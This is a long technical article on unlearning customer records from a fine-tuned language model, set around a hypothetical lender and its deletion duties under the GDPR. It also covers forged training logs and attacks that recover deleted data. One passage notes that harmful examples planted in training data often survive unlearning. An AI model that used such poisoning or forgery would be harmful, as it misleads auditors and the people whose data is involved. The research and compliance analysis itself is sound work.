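Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is usually the ordinary training loss on the retained records, and $\alpha$ sets how much those records count. The methods differ mainly in their choice of $L_{\text{forget}}$.

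Unlike retraining, these methods need the 2020 files, so the lender has to run them before destroying the files. If the lender destroys the files on schedule and discovers a year later that the weights still hold some of their content, it can no longer use these methods.

### Training in reverse

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of the ordinary training step, so that each step raises the loss on the forget set. This is meant to undo the effect of the original training on those records.

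Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Suppose the model gives the right next token a probability of $p$. A training step changes that token's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. In ordinary training, these changes shrink as $p$ rises towards 1, so the model settles. Gradient ascent instead lowers $p$ towards 0, so the changes approach their maximum size and stay there long after the model has stopped producing the token. Because the same weights produce every other reply, continuing the process soon ruins those too.

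Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. In one test, the model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. A developer could stop training at the best step, but the researchers found no discernible pattern in when that step occurs. Adding the retain term slows the damage but does not remove its cause.

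### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed a loss that weakens the push as the model forgets. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected ones:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

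For the lender, $x$ is a customer's email and $y$ is the staff reply. The top of the fraction is the probability that the model being trained gives to that reply, and the bottom is the probability that the original model gave it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss from falling below zero, however improbable the reply becomes. Without it, the formula reduces to gradient ascent, whose loss can fall without limit.

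Each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $w$ is 1. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, $w$ falls to about 0.02 once the reply is $10^{20}$ times less probable than before. A reply of 100 tokens reaches that point when the probability of each token drops to 63% of its old value. By then, the reply has almost no further effect on the weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under negative preference optimisation (NPO).

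### Altering activations and subtracting weights

Some methods change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations pointing in a random direction, while activations on retained text stay close to the original. LUNAR steers the activations for forgotten questions towards those the model produces when it says it can't answer. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about the meaning of "unlearning", classes RMU as obfuscation and LUNAR as refusal. A model retrained without a customer's file would do neither, since it would answer questions about that customer as it would about anyone else missing from its training data.

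Weight subtraction trains the finished model further on the forget set until it overfits, and treats the resulting change in the weights as what the model learned from those records. It then subtracts that change from the original weights. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), describes a version that needs less compute, which trains an adapter on the forget set and subtracts that. Unlike dropping the 2020 adapter, this would mean subtracting a new adapter that never contributed to the model. The lender would have to assume that the extra training moved the weights the way the original training had.

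A related method, described in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's token scores from the main model's whenever the main model generates text. Even if it works well, this method is a poor fit for a deletion duty. It leaves the original weights unchanged, and it would require keeping a second model trained to remember the files the lender was supposed to destroy.

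### Two hundred invented authors

The benchmark closest to the lender's situation is *TOFU*, for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the authors were invented, a model could learn about them only from the fine-tuning. Five passes over the data raised the overlap between Llama 2 7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 out of 1.

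The benchmark compares each unlearned model with one fine-tuned only on the retained authors. For every question about a forgotten author, it calculates a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test checks whether the two models' ratios have the same distribution. The test's p-value is called the forget quality, and researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A separate utility score combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

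In 2024, Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, two variants that used the retain set (the data to be kept), and training the model to say it didn't know. None worked. With Llama 2 7B and a forget set (the data to be removed) of 1%, forget quality never passed 0.01. With larger forget sets, the models that forgot more became unusable. When asked about one author's future plans, a model answered with "a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

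In one closely studied case, the model's performance fell most on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts. By analogy, the lender should expect damage first in what its model learned from the other 100,000 files, and so in the task it fine-tuned the model to do.

NPO did much better on the same benchmark a few months later. With a retain term, it was the only method Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested that passed 0.05 on the 10% set while keeping most of the model's utility. After they adjusted the balance between the NPO and retain terms, it also passed when they removed 50% and 90% of the authors. When asked about forgotten authors, the model tended to give fluent answers of the right kind but with the wrong facts, much as a retrained model does.

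A high p-value for forget quality means only that the test found no difference. The 1% set has 40 questions, so the test detects a difference at the usual threshold only if the two distributions differ by about 30 percentage points at some value. With 300 questions, 11 points are enough. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a score of 0.99 out of a possible 1 for the assistant-model method, but this was on the 40-question set, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

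### News articles

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text and required more of the unlearning methods. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on BBC news articles published after the model's release, then tried eight methods of removing some of the articles. The table shows some of the results. The copying and answering columns measure overlap with the real text, out of 100. Privacy leakage measures how far a membership test's result on the removed articles differs from its result on a model retrained without them, so 0 is ideal. A large negative number means the articles still look like training data.

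| Model | Copies removed articles | Answers questions about them | Privacy leakage | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without them | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
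| Weight subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

Gradient ascent came closest to the right privacy score, but it left the model unable to answer anything. Weight subtraction removed almost nothing. Negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain term nearly stopped the model from copying the articles, but the model still answered questions about them far better than the retrained model. This is a serious failure under a duty to delete records, because a customer's missed payment is personal data whatever wording the model uses.

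Privacy leakage scores above 100 show the opposite fault, over-unlearning. The method made the model assign the removed articles such low probabilities that they stood out from articles it had never seen. If the lender did this to a customer's file, someone who already had the text could tell from its unusually low probability that the file had once been in the training set.

### Better results in 2025 and 2026

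In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on eight methods using TOFU's 10% forget set, with 27 tuning attempts for each method. They combined the scores for forgetting, privacy and utility so that a low score on any one sharply lowers the total.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
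| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because even a model never trained on an author can guess some answers. A method that scores much higher has forgotten too much, which lowers its privacy score. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, forgot almost exactly as much as the retrained model and lost no utility. Its overall score was close to the retrained model's, but its privacy score was 0.63, compared with 1 for the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

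Three papers report further progress on TOFU. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that its method, EASE, had the best combined score on Llama 2 7B at all three forget-set sizes, matching or approaching the retrained model and keeping more utility than competing methods. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains a scorer alongside the model to rate how much each token matters to the forgetting. With Llama 3.1 8B and the 10% forget set, its method was the only one of the strongest to avoid a major loss of utility. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) limits changes to the weights to protect the model's other abilities, and reports higher forget quality on the 1% and 5% sets.

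These results are much better than those of early 2024, and they strongly suggest that at least some fine-tuned records can be unlearned. But TOFU is small and public, and developers have had nearly three years to design methods that do well on it. Good scores on 200 tidy biographies are encouraging for 120,000 customer files that share the same phrases and procedures, but they don't replace testing on those files.

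### A yearly cohort, year after year

In the lender's first year, the forget set is a sixth of the training data, a larger share than in TOFU's largest standard set. NPO's results at 50% and 90% suggest that size alone doesn't make unlearning fail, at least for invented authors. But in experiments on news articles, when Lee and colleagues raised the amount of text to remove from 0.8 million tokens to 3.3 million, the models' performance on retained articles fell and was lowest at the largest size.

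It also fell when they removed the 3.3 million tokens in four successive batches. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) found the same over five requests on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or trained on "I don't know" answers eventually collapsed. The paper proposes an addition to existing methods that restricts the direction of each new weight change. This slowed the losses, and from the third request onwards every method kept more utility with it than without it. One competing method kept the most utility, but mainly because it unlearned little.

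Approximate unlearning is normally attractive because it takes little compute, an amount Lee and colleagues call negligible compared with retraining. This holds for removing one customer, but not for removing a whole year of files. Their experiments ran for up to ten passes over the forget set. At ten passes, with one retained file for every expired one, the lender would process 400,000 examples to remove the 2020 files. Retraining takes three passes over 100,000 files, or 300,000 examples, and produces the model that unlearning tries to approximate.

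The comparison becomes odder each year as more files in the original training set expire. By the end of 2031 all of them will have expired, and the correct result of unlearning them will be the base model, which the lender can get by deleting its adapter.

### Compressing the model

Companies often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One method, quantisation, rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values so that it takes fewer bits to store. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how this affects unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models unlearned using methods with a retain term kept on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression, and 83% after compression to 4 bits.

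They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers use small steps to protect the rest of the model. Suppose compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318. Both values round to 0.03. If this happens to most weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original. Larger steps help but do more damage to the model's other abilities.

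Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced much of the problem to the unlearning software. Five of the seven public code collections they checked save memory by storing the weights in a 16-bit format during unlearning on a single processor. For weights around 0.02, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.00012 apart. A typical unlearning step of 0.00001 is less than a tenth of that gap, so the software rounds the weight back to its old value every time. In the two most widely used collections, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, where some 4-bit formats erase them.

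Yuan and Yuan then changed only the rounding, moving each weight up or down at random so that small steps are preserved on average. On the news benchmark, the score for copying removed articles after 4-bit compression fell from 30.2 to 0.09. At the same settings, though, the corrected software made models forget too much, so unlearning had to stop earlier. With the earlier stop, models regained about 2 points after compression, compared with 25 for the original software. The membership test still showed some leakage, and the fix prevented only 30% to 50% of the recovery under coarser compression.

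So the 83% figure reflects both a software fault and a weakness of the methods. A lender that ran the common code on one processor would still encounter the fault. It should test the compressed model it uses to answer customers, as well as the version on which it ran the unlearning.

### Training the model again

Unlearned content can also return when someone trains the model further. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forget set and compared how quickly they recovered the answers with how quickly a model that had never seen the answers learned them. The unlearned models scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means they were no faster, judged by how much their answers overlapped with the correct ones. Many of them had evidently kept something that made relearning easier.

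The lender wouldn't deliberately train on expired files again, so the effect of training on other data matters more. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a small amount of harmless further fine-tuning revealed information that had seemed forgotten in earlier tests. Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect without any unlearning, when further training on related text brought out email addresses. A lender that unlearns the 2020 files and then builds its 2027 model on the resulting model would risk this with every new customer file. It can avoid the risk by starting the new model from the original base.

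### Removing a record or preventing an answer

The experiments measure two different things, the removal of training data and the prevention of outputs, and much of the criticism of unlearning is that researchers confuse them. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argue that these are separate goals. A model can still produce a fact after the developer removes a record of it, if other training data or the prompt contains that fact. A model can also retain a fact in its weights and never output it.

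Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely defined set of records. They would call NPO "output suppression" because it lowers the probability of certain answers and doesn't generally produce a model like the retrained one. On their account, TOFU sets the right target, although several later papers use its questions and leave out the retrained model. MUSE compares models with a retrained one for privacy but often treats lower copying scores as better in themselves. Two other well-known benchmarks, RWKU and WMDP, test whether a model has stopped answering questions about famous people or hazardous subjects. Neither has a set of records to delete or a retrained model for comparison, so good results on them are weak evidence that the lender could remove a customer's file.

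Yoon and colleagues also point out that a model can learn skills as well as facts from records. They cite experiments in which researchers planted harmful examples in the training data, and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour the examples had caused. A model that matched the retrained one would therefore also lose any skill it had learned only from the 2020 files.

Yoon and colleagues' definition is stricter about skills than the law is. Storage limitation and the EDPB's test both concern data about identifiable people, and the ability to answer a complaint about a loan doesn't identify anyone. But a model that merely declines to answer doesn't meet the legal standard, because the EDPB's test also covers direct extraction of personal data from the weights.

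Yoon and colleagues answer several arguments in favour of these methods. One is that the main danger in many products is a user seeing something they shouldn't, so a model that reliably doesn't output it may be enough. Yoon and colleagues agree where that is the whole aim, but not where the aim is to remove what the model learned. Another argument is that retraining a very large model is often impossible, so the strict standard seems impractical. They reply that difficulty doesn't change what a method has achieved, and that developers can compare it with the nearest available substitute. The lender can retrain its adapter overnight, so this objection has little force in its case.

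A retrained model may also be a poor ideal, since a model that has lost the facts may invent wrong ones. If the lender's model invents a default and attributes it to a real customer, that is inaccurate personal data. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from removal, and accept that a developer may want to solve both. They also think it is a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as a broad term, preceded by labels such as "data" or "behaviour", if each label has its own standard of proof.

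In their review *Unlearning Imperative*, Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) see unlearning as a possible compromise that would let organisations meet privacy requests without the cost of retraining, but they conclude that robust and verifiable unlearning is still unresolved. In their survey, Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that in deployed systems, tests on the model alone can't show that unlearned content is gone from search indexes and stored conversations, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

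### When similar records stay behind

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning when the training set contains other versions of the deleted record. They fine-tuned small language models on questions and answers together with many paraphrases of each, then used eight methods to unlearn only the original. In almost every case, the model answered the deleted question better if the paraphrases had stayed in the training set. It could usually still answer the paraphrased questions. With small image classifiers, the researchers could reconstruct a deleted picture even after retraining from scratch, if similar pictures remained.

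They conclude that unlearning should remove the influence a record shares with its near-copies, and that even retraining can fail to do this. Yoon and colleagues argue instead that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to use information that also appears in records the developer may keep.

For personal data, whether a similar record also belongs in the forget set depends on whom it is about. If a customer wrote three emails about the same missed payment and all three became training examples, the lender has to include all of them, because each contains that customer's data. If two customers missed a payment in the same month and received nearly identical replies, the second customer's file doesn't require the lender to do anything more about the first. An automatic search for similar text would find both kinds of record and couldn't tell them apart, but the lender, unlike most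 developers, can search its training examples by account number and name.

### Where the methods could help the lender

Even TOFU could mislead the lender. Its models had learned the details of its fictional authors almost perfectly, so their failure to answer afterwards showed that unlearning had an effect. If a default appeared in only one training example, the lender's model would probably get its details wrong almost every time, even before unlearning. Every method, including one that did nothing, would then pass a test that only checks answers. To learn whether unlearning had worked, the lender would have to compare the probabilities its model assigns to those details with those from a model trained without the file.

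For the yearly expiry, retraining is the better choice because it costs about the same and avoids these doubts. For a single erasure request, though, ten passes over the file and ten retained ones would take seconds, and in the experiments unlearning consistently harmed models least when the forget set was small. If a request arrived in March and the lender planned to retrain in April, it could unlearn the file at once, run an output filter, which the CNIL allows during such delays, and discard the adjusted weights when the retrained model was ready.

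## How anyone could show that a record is gone

Suppose the lender has removed the 2020 files from its model and a regulator asks for proof. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the lender to provide it. An inspector can't search a model's weights for a deleted record the way they could search a database. The lender therefore needs other evidence, such as a mathematical guarantee about its method, a log of the training run or tests on the finished model.

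### What a certificate guarantees

The usual standard for a certificate is a looser version of exact unlearning, in which the probabilities of the possible models need only be close. Let $U$ be the weights after unlearning and $R$ the weights from a reference procedure that never used the deleted records. The unlearning method meets the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ standard if, for every set $O$ of possible weights,

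$$\Pr[U\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in O]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in O]+\delta$$

This means no outcome may be much more likely under one procedure than under the other. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 2.7 when it is 1, while $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, often 0.00001. For example, $O$ could be every set of weights that would make a membership test flag one customer's file. If the test flags 1% of files that a model has never seen, then with $\varepsilon$ at 1 it can flag a deleted file at most about 2.7% of the time.

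The standard says nothing about quality. A method that replaced the weights with random numbers would meet it perfectly.

### Which models can have one

Certificates are most practical for simple models, such as one that predicts a customer's repayments as a weighted sum of a few inputs. The loss of such a model is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. Deleting records moves that point, and a calculation called a Newton step estimates where it goes:

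$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+H^{-1}g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the deleted records, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the loss on the remaining records curves. Random noise then hides the small error in the estimate. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, credit Guo and colleagues with establishing certified removal for a one-step update of this kind in 2020. They add that such methods often require the developer to store $H$ or have access to the full dataset. For an adapter with 10 million weights, $H$ would have 100 trillion entries, one for every pair of weights, and take up 200 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

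Differential privacy is another way to show that records are gone. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) notes that training which is private enough for changes of $m$ records automatically meets the standard for deleting $m$ records. This is hard to achieve for a year of files. In the simplest version, the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of records, so a very strict 0.001 for one file becomes 20 for 20,000 files. At that level, removing the files could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

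For neural networks, predicting the effect of removing a record is a harder problem than storage. Their loss has many minima, so removing one record can steer the rest of training towards a different minimum, and no simple formula predicts how far the weights will move. *SoK* (2026), a survey, identifies this as a key barrier to certificates for deep networks. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to each record's influence, but when training itself is noisy, it provides a full certificate only for ridge regression, a standard linear method. In its experiments, the researchers froze most of a network and trained only the final linear layer. The lender could build a credit score that way, but its adapter changes layers throughout a language model.

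Noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova and colleagues introduced in 2025, can certify deletion from any model. It limits the size of the weights, then continues training on the retained records while adding random noise to every weight at every step. The noise hides what remains of the deleted records, but it can also erase what the model learned from the other records. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a small image classifier fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further training steps.

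Dolgova and Stich also explain why a method with this kind of certificate can't guarantee a good model and also be much faster than retraining. The certificate has to hold for any starting weights, including random ones, and the number of steps is fixed in advance. Suppose 100 steps turned the lender's old model into a good certified one. The guarantee would then require 100 steps from random weights to produce a model that was almost as good, which would amount to retraining in 100 steps. The argument covers only certificates that ignore where training starts, and they don't claim that better certificates are impossible.

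Their own method adds noise to one block of weights at a time and sets the amount from an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. After they removed one of ten categories of picture, accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and the removal took under a minute, compared with 46 minutes. The certificate depends on the estimate being right, and the estimate came from ten pairs of training runs, with some of the data left out of one run in each pair. Doing those runs might be worthwhile for a developer with many similar requests, but it makes little sense for the lender's yearly expiry, which a single retraining run would handle.

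Those experiments used only small image classifiers. For language models, Lizzo and Heck still list formal guarantees among the open problems.

### Why the weights cannot settle it

A certificate describes the range of models that a method could produce, but an auditor who receives the lender's weights has only one of them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this one model could have arisen with or without a particular record.

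Thudi and colleagues start from the fact that a training step averages over a batch, so a different batch, without the customer's file, might move the weights by almost exactly the same amount. They searched for substitute batches for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and matched individual steps to within 0.0001, or about 0.000001 with large batches. They also proved that a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting similar data can almost always find a substitute within any fixed margin of error.

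A dishonest company could therefore leave its model unchanged, swap the deleted record out of its training log and present the log as proof of retraining. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can credibly claim only to have run a particular procedure, and that an outside party has to check the claim. Certified methods need the same check, because the certificate holds only if the company ran the method.

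Forging a training log can be difficult because an auditor can repeat the recorded steps and compare the results. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much a training step varies when someone honestly repeats it, since processors may add numbers in a different order each time. At ordinary precision, the differences were no larger than about 0.000001. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than these differences, so an auditor would notice.

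Replacing a single record is harder to detect. In one 16-bit format, the errors in forged steps were sometimes no larger than those in honest ones, though the forger's success varied greatly between records and stages of training. For the lender, a log is therefore better evidence for the yearly expiry than for a single request. An average batch of 240 files contains 40 from 2020, so a forger would have to replace about a sixth of nearly every batch.

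The lender can make a log much harder to forge by recording the random seeds and switching off the software setting that lets the order of calculations vary. With those settings, Suliman and colleagues got identical weights when they repeated a run on the same hardware and software, which would let an auditor reject any difference. Different hardware still produced small errors. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports strict checking by proving that the share of possible data that could serve as a forgery shrinks as the auditor's tolerance falls. Strict checking, like exact replay, may be impossible on a rented fine-tuning service.

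An auditor who repeats the run also needs the training files. The log of a new run without the 2020 files contains none of them. But if the new run includes files from 2021, the lender must start destroying those in January 2027, and an exact repeat becomes impossible. If the lender leaves out every file it will have to destroy while the model is in use, an auditor can repeat the run at any time in that period.

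Cryptography might remove the need to show anyone the files. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The system also includes defences against two known ways of forging training steps. But even a perfect proof of retraining can't rule out that the lender kept a copy of its old adapter.

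### Testing one record at a time

Tests on the finished model can show that a record remains, but they can't prove that it is gone. Many researchers test unlearning by applying one decision rule to every deleted record. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues instead built a separate rule for each record. They trained many models with the record and then applied unlearning to remove it, trained many others without it, and compared the two groups' confidence on that record.

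On small image classifiers, both kinds of test were over 78% accurate before unlearning, compared with 50% for guessing. After the two best unlearning methods, the ordinary test's accuracy fell below 55%, but the per-record test beat guessing by two to three times as much as the ordinary test did. Using only the ordinary test could therefore make unlearning look more successful than it was.

The gap was also large for language models. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on examples that included 100 invented private facts, such as a person's salary, and then tried to remove those facts. The per-record test was still at least 80% accurate on them afterwards. PaLM 2 had memorised all 100, which is unlikely to happen with most of the lender's files. The researchers also tried only two basic removal methods, one of them gradient ascent, so newer methods may do better. Still, the result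 shows that a good average score can hide records that remain easy to detect.

This is partly because records disappear at different speeds. Random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass, over-unlearning had made them as easy to detect as at the start. Some deleted pictures became easier to detect after unlearning, and with one method, so did nearly 70% of the pictures meant to stay. The lender should therefore also test the customer files it keeps, as it should after retraining.

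Per-record tests take a lot of computation. The PaLM 2 experiment needed 2,400 models. A smaller version, with ten unlearned and ten retrained models, would take the lender about 290 hours on one processor at the speed of the Pythia run. The lender would then have to destroy every test model that had trained on the 2020 files.

A test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 200 of the 20,000 deleted files even if deletion had been perfect. If the errors were independent, the count would fall between about 172 and 228 in 95% of such tests. A count of 300 would be strong evidence that something remained, but the lender couldn't tell from it which customers were affected. Under a certificate with $\varepsilon$ at 1, the average count could be as high as about 544.

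A failure to flag a single customer's file would prove even less, because at the same false positive rate the test by Ilić and colleagues missed most of the training records in adapters. The lender can improve the yearly test by keeping some 2020 files out of the original training set. If the test flags the deleted files no more often than these held-out files, it provides no evidence that the model retains information from the deleted files as a group.

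### What a deletion can reveal

Deleting a record can expose it to someone who saw the system before and after. Suppose a lender publishes the total that its customers owe, and the figure drops from €5,000,000 to €4,998,160 when one customer's data is deleted. Anyone who knows whose data was deleted can work out that this customer owed €1,840. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that even perfect retraining has this problem, so an $\varepsilon$ of zero doesn't prevent it.

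A deletion can also expose someone whose record remains. If five customers owe €100, €200, €300, €400 and €500, the median is €300. When the customer who owes €500 leaves, the two middle values are €200 and €300. Publishing the lower one as the new median reveals another customer's debt. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for one specially designed calculation, someone who controls a tiny share of the records could reconstruct almost all the others by deleting their own, even though publishing a single result would have been private. Language models are much messier than this extreme case.

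Simple models are vulnerable for the same reason that they are easy to certify. Rearranging the Newton step gives

$$H(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta)=g$$

In a linear model, $g$ for one deleted record is the record's inputs multiplied by a single number. Someone with both versions of the weights and a good estimate of $H$ can therefore work out the inputs up to that multiple. Grasshoff and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bertran and colleagues that recovered deleted data from simple models with high confidence.

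Other attacks work on neural networks, though they usually recover less. Most compare the old and new versions of a model, including the attack on language models in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed only the new version to infer which category of picture a developer had removed from a small classifier. A similar attack on the lender's model might reveal that the lender had removed every file about one product, but not whose files they were.

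The lender can withdraw the old version promptly and group deletions so that a change in the model doesn't point to one customer. Protecting customers this way conflicts slightly with an auditor's needs. Repeating the original run with the same seeds and order makes the log easier to check, but any difference between the two models then comes entirely from the deleted records. The lender should give the auditor access to both versions under strict controls and let everyone else use only the new one.

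### What to keep as proof

A defensible deletion file for the lender's yearly expiry would contain:

- the rule that selected the files, the number deleted and the date, without the customers' names
- a cryptographic fingerprint of the new training set, with the code, seeds, batch order, software versions and hardware
- the date on which the lender deleted each old adapter, checkpoint and copy, and confirmations from anyone else who had one
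- test results for deleted, retained and never-used files, with the false positive rate and the results for the worst-affected records
- the name of whoever checked the log independently, and what they repeated

The lender should avoid storing a fingerprint of each deleted account number, because someone could try every possible number until one matched. If the lender used approximate unlearning, the file should include a comparison with a retrained model, and the lender would have to explain why it didn't use that model instead.

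No regulator appears to have set a technical standard for proving that a record is gone. Grasshoff and colleagues found in June 2026 that controllers must verify approximate unlearning but have no standard mechanism for doing so. The EDPB hasn't specified a value of $\varepsilon$, a required test or an acceptable error rate for its "insignificant" threshold. The sworn statements that the FTC required from Everalbum covered only the destruction of whole models.

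## Filters, external databases and private training as substitutes for deletion

The lender would have far less to prove if it never had to remove anything from the model's weights. It could block old customers' details from replies, keep those details in a database outside the model, or train the model so that no single file affects it much.

### Filters that look for personal data

An output filter checks each reply before the customer sees it, and masks or blocks part of it. General filters look for anything that resembles personal data. They usually combine fixed patterns, which work well for email addresses and account numbers, with named entity recognition, in which a small model labels words that are probably names or places. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs for cleaning text before it enters a model, and counts both the personal data they miss and the business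 terms they remove by mistake.

Detection works best on details with a fixed format. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text, Microsoft's Presidio found every US social security number, and spaCy, another common tool, found 95.1% of people's names. A language model did worse, missing 22.3% of names and producing unusable output for 2.5% of the texts. Sensitive details without a fixed format are harder to detect. On the multilingual benchmark *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details and 2% of partial mentions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, found 74% and 77% of the most sensitive details.

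Small error rates add up in a long document. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested software that removes names and mentions of race and skin colour from police reports, so that Californian prosecutors can decide whether to bring charges without seeing them. After the researchers used earlier errors to cut the failure rate by nearly 80%, the latest version still left at least one such detail in 3.3% of reports. The lender's emails are probably shorter than most police reports, and a miss would matter only if the model had put an old customer's details in that reply.

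The lender's filter could let the current customer's details through by comparing every name, date and amount in a reply with the account details in the prompt, and masking whatever doesn't match. This wouldn't require a list of former customers, but it would still miss anything the detector didn't recognise, such as a description of someone's divorce that doesn't name them.

### Name blocklists

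In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer" and "Brian Hood". Hood is an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false and damaging statements. A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that acted on the model's output, whatever the context. Other people who shared a blocked name were therefore affected. The software developer Willison (2024) noted that OpenAI's programming interface still worked, which suggests the block was in the consumer app, not the model. OpenAI later unblocked "David Mayer" but left other names blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

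Users worked out who was on the list just by typing names, which is the kind of exposure the CNIL warns about.

A blocklist is also a record of the people on it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from someone who wanted to see how OpenAI used their data for training, and then objected to that use. OpenAI replied that it had no index linking its training data to individuals, but offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. To run that filter, OpenAI must keep something to match against, such as an email address. Keeping it is reasonable for a person who has objected, but harder to justify for the 2020 customers, who made no request. Storing their names in coded form wouldn't help, because the lender could still check whether any given person was on the list.

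### Can suppression count as erasure?

The GDPR doesn't define erasure. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* notes that anonymising, purging and delisting data have all counted as deletion, depending on the case. Delisting is the closest to a filter, because a search engine stops showing a page in the results for someone's name but the page stays online. A developer could argue that blocking a model's output should also count as deletion.

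The comparison fails because the page belongs to a publisher, which may have its own right to keep it, such as freedom of the press, while the lender holds the weights itself. Once the retention period ends, the lender has no right to keep the 2020 customers' data in any form. The comparison with anonymisation also fails, because the lender can switch off the filter and query the model.

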